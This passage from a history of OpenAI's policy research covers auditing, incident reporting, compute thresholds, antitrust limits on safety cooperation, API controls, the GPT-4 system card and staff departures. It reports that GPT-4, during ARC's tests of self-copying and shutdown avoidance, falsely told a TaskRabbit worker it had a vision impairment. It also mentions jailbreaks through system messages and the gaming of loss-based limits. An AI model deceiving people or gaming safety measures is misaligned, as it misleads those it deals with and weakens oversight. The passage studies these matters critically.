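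They also listed several simplifications in their model. It treats investing in safety as a deliberate, all-or-nothing choice, but real companies invest to varying degrees and may neglect safety unintentionally. The model also assumes that each company knows exactly what the other is doing. In practice, a company may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its promise, which leaves it with no clear breach to respond to.

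### Claims that outsiders can check

In April 2020 the team addressed this difficulty in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report written with researchers from about 30 institutions. The report noted that many companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether they followed them. Passengers trust an aeroplane because of the technology, laws and institutions that make flying safe, not because the manufacturer advertises its concern for safety. The report recommended that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out false and that people can test with evidence and argument. For example, "An outside team tested this model for two weeks before release" is much easier to test than "We take safety seriously."

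Ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, including Clark, Askell, Hadfield and Krueger. The ten recommendations were:

- **Institutions:** set up a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits; run red-team exercises; pay bounties to people who find bias or safety flaws; share information about AI incidents.
- **Software:** set standards for audit trails, which record how developers built and used a safety-critical system; support research on interpreting what happens inside models; develop tools that protect privacy in machine learning.
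- **Hardware:** build security features into AI chips; measure the computing power of one project in great detail; fund computing for academic researchers.

Brundage and colleagues said that checking claims would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be checked and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. In the 2019 model, better evidence can raise *p*, but it can lower *c* only if someone punishes the developers it exposes.

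### Third-party auditing

Besides testing a model, an auditor may need to see how the company made a decision, how it protects the model's weights, and whether staff followed the company's rules. Brundage and colleagues asked for research on how to fund audits as well as how to conduct them, because an auditor whose income depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient.

By 2026, outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had tested many leading models, as had government institutes in Britain and the United States. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards "embedded evaluations". The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Most of this work still depends on the developer's consent. An evaluator that can examine only what the company offers can check a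 claim about one model, but it cannot easily find a problem the company has left out.

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes audits but does not sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. This improves on the 2020 recommendation, since a statement that a company "passed an audit" reveals little about how thorough the audit was. The scale does not itself oblige any company to accept the higher levels.

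### Incident sharing

A developer that learns why its system failed can help competitors avoid the same failure. But if it is the only one to publish such details, it takes on embarrassment and legal risk while the others learn from it without taking any. Sharing incidents is therefore a small collective action problem, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommended collaborative channels as well as individual disclosure.

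The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects reports of harm, mostly from the press, so it is useful for failures that reach the public but misses most of what happens inside a laboratory. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These rules reduce the disadvantage of reporting honestly because competitors must report too. However, other developers can learn from these reports only if officials pass on the technical cause.

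### Compute measurement

OpenAI's 2018 estimates of the computing power used in training were rough, and companies could count differently, for example by including or excluding failed runs and preliminary experiments. Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one laboratory to measure the computing power used in a single project very precisely and report whether others could use the same method.

OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report", however, did not disclose the model's training compute, citing competition and safety. Governments still based rules on this measure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26. A developer close to a threshold therefore has an interest in how it counts its training compute.

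A count of training operations can be accurate and still be a poor measure of what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws that rely on such counts largely assume that more pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, is the path to more capable AI. But companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it.

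### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed a way to combine technical expertise with legal force. Government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show they were able to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to achieve the required outcome at the lowest cost. Government would check the results and could suspend or withdraw a licence. The paper used the example of commercial drones, where the danger was an attacker tricking the drone's AI.

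Private regulation is attractive because officials would not need to know the best technical method in advance. A private regulator could also hire specialists at market salaries and work in several countries.

Private regulators could be captured, meaning that they would serve the companies they are supposed to control. Companies would choose and pay their regulators, so a lenient one could win more clients. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of mortgage securities paid for ratings that proved far too generous. Clark and Hadfield replied that government would supervise the private regulators and judge them by results, so a regulator that let its clients fall short would risk its whole business. This reply is convincing for frequent accidents that officials can count, but much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lenient regulator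 could have a perfect record until the first one. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let them do without.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, used a similar design. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. It did not pass that year. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Clark and Hadfield wanted to make companies buy regulation. Because of the legal protection, a certificate from a lenient organisation could also have left victims worse off than no certificate.

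### The limits set by antitrust law

Companies that cooperate on safety may break the law if they also restrict competition. Askell and colleagues recognised this, and the 2020 report had an appendix on it. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who worked on policy at OpenAI, studied the problem in *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*. When competitors agree not to make a product, American courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it had good effects. They are sometimes more willing to examine a professional body's standards in detail, so O'Keefe considered whether AI engineers could regulate themselves through such a body.

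Under US antitrust law, a company cannot defend an agreement with competitors simply by showing that it makes people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, because the court was concerned with the ban's effect on competition. Joint research and common tests are fairly easy to defend under this approach, since companies can still compete to build better products. A joint promise to delay or abandon a product is much harder to defend.

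O'Keefe also led work on the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Askell and colleagues thought agreements to share the gains from winning could make a race less severe. In their model, sharing lowers the payoff *c* for a company that wins by cutting corners and can raise the payoff *b* for the careful company that loses.

### The exchange over capability limits in late 2026

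In November 2026, OpenAI tried to start a more demanding kind of cooperation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure that developers could use to compare models and set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

Pachocki suggested that laboratories accept a series of shared ceilings, set partly by loss, and stay below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

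On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

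Altman and Brockman gave the same reason for shared rules as Askell and colleagues had, that cautious companies might otherwise fall behind. OpenAI said its pause that September in training and testing its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the assumption that speed is valuable. OpenAI also had strong reasons to keep going. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, an OpenAI blog post earlier in the year had called for coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development, and had also made building an automated AI researcher a core goal.

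Anthropic responded within two weeks, on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. The 2019 paper had recommended this reciprocal openness. But Kaplan thought loss was an inadequate basis for a limit.

One problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score for general ability, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

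Kaplan also argued that a developer could, with almost no downside, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He added that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought carried a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic had evidence that flawed training environments had contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is still a serious objection.

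A few days earlier, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) had raised another difficulty. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and companies do this differently, so two models that predict a passage equally well can have different perplexities. Suppose each model needs 1,000 bits to encode the passage. A model that divides it into 200 tokens needs 5 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2^5, or 32. One that divides it into 250 tokens needs 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16. Measuring bits per character would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

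An independent auditor could solve part of the problem by running each company's pretrained model on the same secret text to verify the company's self-reported number. An audit would not stop a company from deliberately training a model to have a misleadingly poor loss. Kaplan also wanted developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to control, but they are harder to reduce to one number that every company would accept.

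By the standard of the 2019 model, the exchange improved trust a little but barely changed the payoffs. Each company learned something about the other's progress, but neither proposed a penalty that would make crossing a limit unprofitable. Adding one by private agreement would increase the antitrust risk, since the companies would be punishing each other for making better products. Kaplan described Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could adopt individually. That is legally safer, because antitrust law mainly concerns agreements, but less reassuring to a company that fears being the only careful one. Altman pointed to the White House Accords, under which laboratories had agreed to establish safety standards, but official encouragement does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. Congress could make the limits compulsory, which would remove most of that legal risk and allow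 real penalties.

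## Policy research inside a product company, and the departures of 2020 to 2024

In June 2020, two months after the report on verifiable claims, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API). Other companies' software could use it to send text to GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and get text back. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. The Policy team, which had worked on which GPT-2 weights to publish and when, now had to work out who should be allowed to use a model and for what.

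### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were too large for most small companies to run themselves. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not withdraw published weights. The 2018 report on malicious use had called this arrangement central access licensing.

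OpenAI had commercial as well as safety motives for the API. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff, Shevlane traced the API to an internal tool that let employees experiment with GPT-3. One employee told him that colleagues then realised it might be good enough to sell, and that OpenAI had some incentive to show Microsoft, its main investor, that it could make money.

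Shevlane thought the API gave OpenAI much finer control than staged release had. OpenAI could let one company use GPT-3 to answer questions and forbid another to write political posts with the same model. It could also see how people used the model and change the rules afterwards. But this control depended on GPT-3 being expensive to copy, and it did not stop ideas from spreading. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his own version of GPT-2, told Shevlane that the real damage came from the GPT-3 paper, which showed other developers that simply making models bigger worked. OpenAI's staff had worried about this too, so they delayed the paper and tried to make it dull.

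### The controls

Developers in the private beta needed OpenAI's approval before they could launch an application. Reviewers asked how risky it was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. They were most wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Developers could reduce the risk, for example by restricting the topics or having a person check the output.

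OpenAI also limited how much text each customer could generate and, at first, how long each output could be. The quotas also made it harder to collect enough of GPT-3's output to train a copy.

OpenAI also monitored applications after approving them. By March 2021 GPT-3 was generating about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read, so OpenAI built classifiers to flag suspicious text. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's developer to add a filter. Some players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

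Monitoring worked less well when the harm came from how the text was used. In 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student with access to the model to run his prompts, and posted the resulting self-help articles online as if a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr stopped after two weeks by choice, not because OpenAI had intervened. He pointed out to Shevlane that nothing in the text of such an article shows that anyone is misusing the model.

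In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries and said better safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). It offered developers a free content filter and published a list of forbidden content, including spam, malware and political campaigning. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate acceptable from harmful uses. A year later, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. Within weeks it launched ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended application its reviewers had been reluctant to approve for other developers. OpenAI could monitor ChatGPT's users directly, but it was now mostly catching misuse after it happened.

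### What the team had predicted wrongly

Brundage, Krueger and six colleagues reviewed the first two years in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). They had designed their rules and detection systems around the dangers they expected, such as political disinformation and, for OpenAI's programming model, malware. OpenAI had since stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

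OpenAI also limited the length of outputs to guard against propaganda, because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. When it tested longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. The team came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger.

This is useful evidence against relying on forecasts, but OpenAI published no counts by type of misuse. Spam is also easier to recognise than a covert political campaign, so the pattern partly reflects what OpenAI could detect.

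A more welcome surprise was that safety work could help sales. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had begun as research on long-term alignment, and customers strongly preferred it to the original model. This weakens the 2019 argument that competition pushes companies to neglect safety, but only for problems that customers notice. Brundage and his co-authors expected more powerful systems to take longer to evaluate, which would reduce immediate profit.

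### Risk assessment before GPT-4

The team also began to assess each major model before release. Its first detailed attempt at this was with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, including Krueger and Brundage, borrowed a method from safety-critical engineering. In that method, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and the conditions that would lead to each, then rank the risks by probability and severity. Khlaaf and her colleagues also considered whether a harm would fall mainly on one group of people.

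The method depends on engineers knowing roughly how a system fails, which nobody did for language models. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore started by testing what Codex could do as instructions became more abstract and the reasoning more complex. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables but did poorly with four or more. It failed every test that required processes running at the same time to coordinate correctly. Changing one word in a prompt could make a correct program incorrect. An expert had to interpret the outputs by hand, so the method was slow, and the results applied only to the model tested.

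OpenAI had published the main findings a year earlier in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), partly to encourage other researchers to include such analyses in major papers. OpenAI judged that Codex did not make it much easier to write malware, but warned that Codex could suggest insecure code and that beginners might trust it too much.

In April 2022 OpenAI published a similar document on DALL·E 2, which generates images from text. OpenAI later called this a system card, a document that describes a model's tested risks and safeguards. In a passage the AI Incident Database reproduces, OpenAI warned that people could use the model to deceive, and that such images could change how much people trust pictures in general. 23 outside researchers had tested the model for flaws before OpenAI opened it to a small group. With GPT-3, scholars had still been studying bias while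 companies were already using the model commercially. Sandhini Agarwal of the policy team had conceded that this order might need to change, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI then widened access quickly. The first preview went to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that by September 2022 anyone could sign up, and more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. The earlier document had also warned that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest in similar technology by showing what was possible, a danger that no restriction on users could remove.

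### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts studied the model for OpenAI, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI named 41 people who had tested the model, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the chemical weapons specialist Dan Kaszeta, and said that taking part did not mean endorsing the release.

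On weapons, the testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. It could suggest vulnerable public targets and companies likely to break export rules. But its instructions were often vague or wrong, especially when they were long, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that the model would mostly help people without scientific training, who would still need materials and equipment. The exercise did not estimate how likely anyone was to try.

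In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails if the tester supplied background on the target. It could also explain some flaws in short programs, but was poor at turning them into working attacks. Another tester connected it to chemistry databases, a search tool and a supplier's catalogue. Given a leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds that were available to buy. OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with a dangerous substance.

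The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to new computers, acquire money and avoid shutdown, and found that they could not. ARC placed the model in a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. This became the most famous passage in the GPT-4 system card, but it exaggerates the model's independence. An ARC researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out.

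OpenAI used the testers' findings to change the model. It trained GPT-4 on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its outputs. It then added a separate check, in which another copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or forbidden content. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. Some of the training prompts came from the outside testers. OpenAI also built new classifiers to monitor users.

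OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 produced abusive text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit it, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures show an improvement on the prompts OpenAI used, but users could still get around the safeguards. One of the most effective ways was to put hostile instructions in the system message, where developers set a model's behaviour.

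### What was missing

OpenAI admitted that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that it had designed most safeguards in English. It also admitted that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. ARC's reassuring result therefore did not strictly apply to the model OpenAI released.

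OpenAI had also asked skilled forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce this risk. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait any longer. It pointed out that recent launches had shown the limits of a quiet approach, especially when a model has new abilities that are easy to use. It did not respond specifically to the advice to wait.

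Nathan Labenz, one of the named testers, wrote in November 2023 that his group had about 30 people, that only half were really engaged, and that most had little skill at prompting. He said OpenAI's staff had given them little direction, so testers often underestimated the model. Labenz saw only part of the work, and he supported the release despite these criticisms. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, argued in Wired that developers should go beyond finding flaws and help institutions defend themselves against the misuse that testing reveals.

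*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out the main choices in such exercises: whom to recruit, how much access to give them and what guidance to provide. The GPT-4 exercise was open to criticism on all three.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) considered whether the GPT-4 system card worked as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. According to the paper, researchers received the card well, but it was overshadowed by the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, which pushed competitors to hurry. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman objected to the paper and reportedly tried to remove her over it.

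The format lasted. OpenAI published another card for its next image generator, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), and other developers adopted similar documents.

### Research on jobs and influence operations

The team also studied effects of models that expert testing does not reveal. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated how many American jobs language models could affect. They took descriptions of about 1,000 occupations from a government database and had both people and GPT-4 judge whether a model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task, with no loss of quality. A task counted fully if a language model alone would be enough, half if the model would need additional software, and not at all otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of the first kind and four of the second, would have an exposure of 0.2 + 0.5 ×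 0.4, or 40%.

"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. The figures do not mean that 19% of workers will lose their jobs, because a worker who becomes faster may do more work. The researchers also did not predict how soon employers would adopt the technology, and the human scorers knew language models better than most of the occupations they scored.

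The other study was *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which OpenAI wrote with Georgetown's CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory after a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021. The researchers expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, which would bring in more propagandists, and harder to spot, because campaigns would no longer need to repeat the same text. They examined possible defences at four points: when developers build a model, when they give people access, when the content spreads and when readers form beliefs. They judged each defence by its feasibility, likely effect and side effects, and found none that would be enough alone.

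This was a structured forecast rather than a measurement. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. These findings support the prediction that propagandists would adopt the technology, but not yet the fear that it would make them much more successful.

Team members also helped write four widely discussed policy papers:

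- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with reporting to regulators and possibly licences.
- *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) suggested how developers and users could keep control of AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, for example by requiring approval for important actions.
- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that governments could regulate AI through chips, which are easier to count and restrict than data or algorithms.
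- *Personhood Credentials* (2024) explored ways for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are.

### The first departures and the reorganisation

Most of the people who had started the team had left by then. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with Clark and several other colleagues. Askell joined them in 2021. Amodei later said that the group had its own view of how to build powerful AI safely, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He denied that they had left over commercialisation or the deal with Microsoft. Clark and Askell may have had further reasons. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Dario and Daniela Amodei had reportedly tried to push Altman out over safety concerns, which Anthropic disputes.

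Brundage went on to lead Policy Research, while OpenAI hired Anna Makanju, a former national security official, to handle its relations with governments. Brundage later became Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world could manage increasingly capable AI.

### The departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024. He said that people focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalised. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what to publish. He estimated that only about 16 of some 30 employees working on AGI safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

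Krueger gave notice on 14 May 2024. She wrote on X that she had decided independently, hours before she learned that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, were leaving. She shared their concerns and had others. She wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency and policy enforcement, and to do more about AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment.

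Brundage announced his departure on 23 October. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave three reasons, which he said were hard to rank. First, he wanted more time and freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not write about everything he thought important. He considered some constraints reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Second, he wanted to be independent, because he thought people rightly distrust policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Third, he had done much of what he set out to do and had already told OpenAI's leaders where he saw gaps. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leadership would not find this controversial. He still encouraged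 people to work there.

Commentators suggested further reasons for Brundage's departure. Obsolete suspected a connection with OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and took his remark about constraints to mean that OpenAI was policing his work too harshly. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, thought that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years and that losing his economics researchers might have finally prompted him to leave. These explanations are plausible, but Brundage gave neither. The timing is also weak evidence, because OpenAI changed so much in 2024 that almost any departure would have coincided with some change at the company.

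OpenAI said it was excited to learn from Brundage's independent research and, according to Meyer, offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. He later founded the auditing institute.

OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness when he left. Pamela Mishkin's economic research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the other staff joined various teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam, who had worked on the Codex analysis. Rosie Campbell, who had joined in 2021 to work on safety policy for the API, left about a month later. She told colleagues that she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for her kind of policy research, and thought she could pursue the mission better from outside. The past year's changes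 and the loss of so many colleagues had also unsettled her.

In December 2025 Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist in the research group, had left after complaining that the group was becoming an advocate for the company. OpenAI rejected the criticism. The newsletter Platformer reported that in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, moved its six or seven members to other teams and made Achiam its chief futurist. The company described this as routine reorganisation.

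In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.
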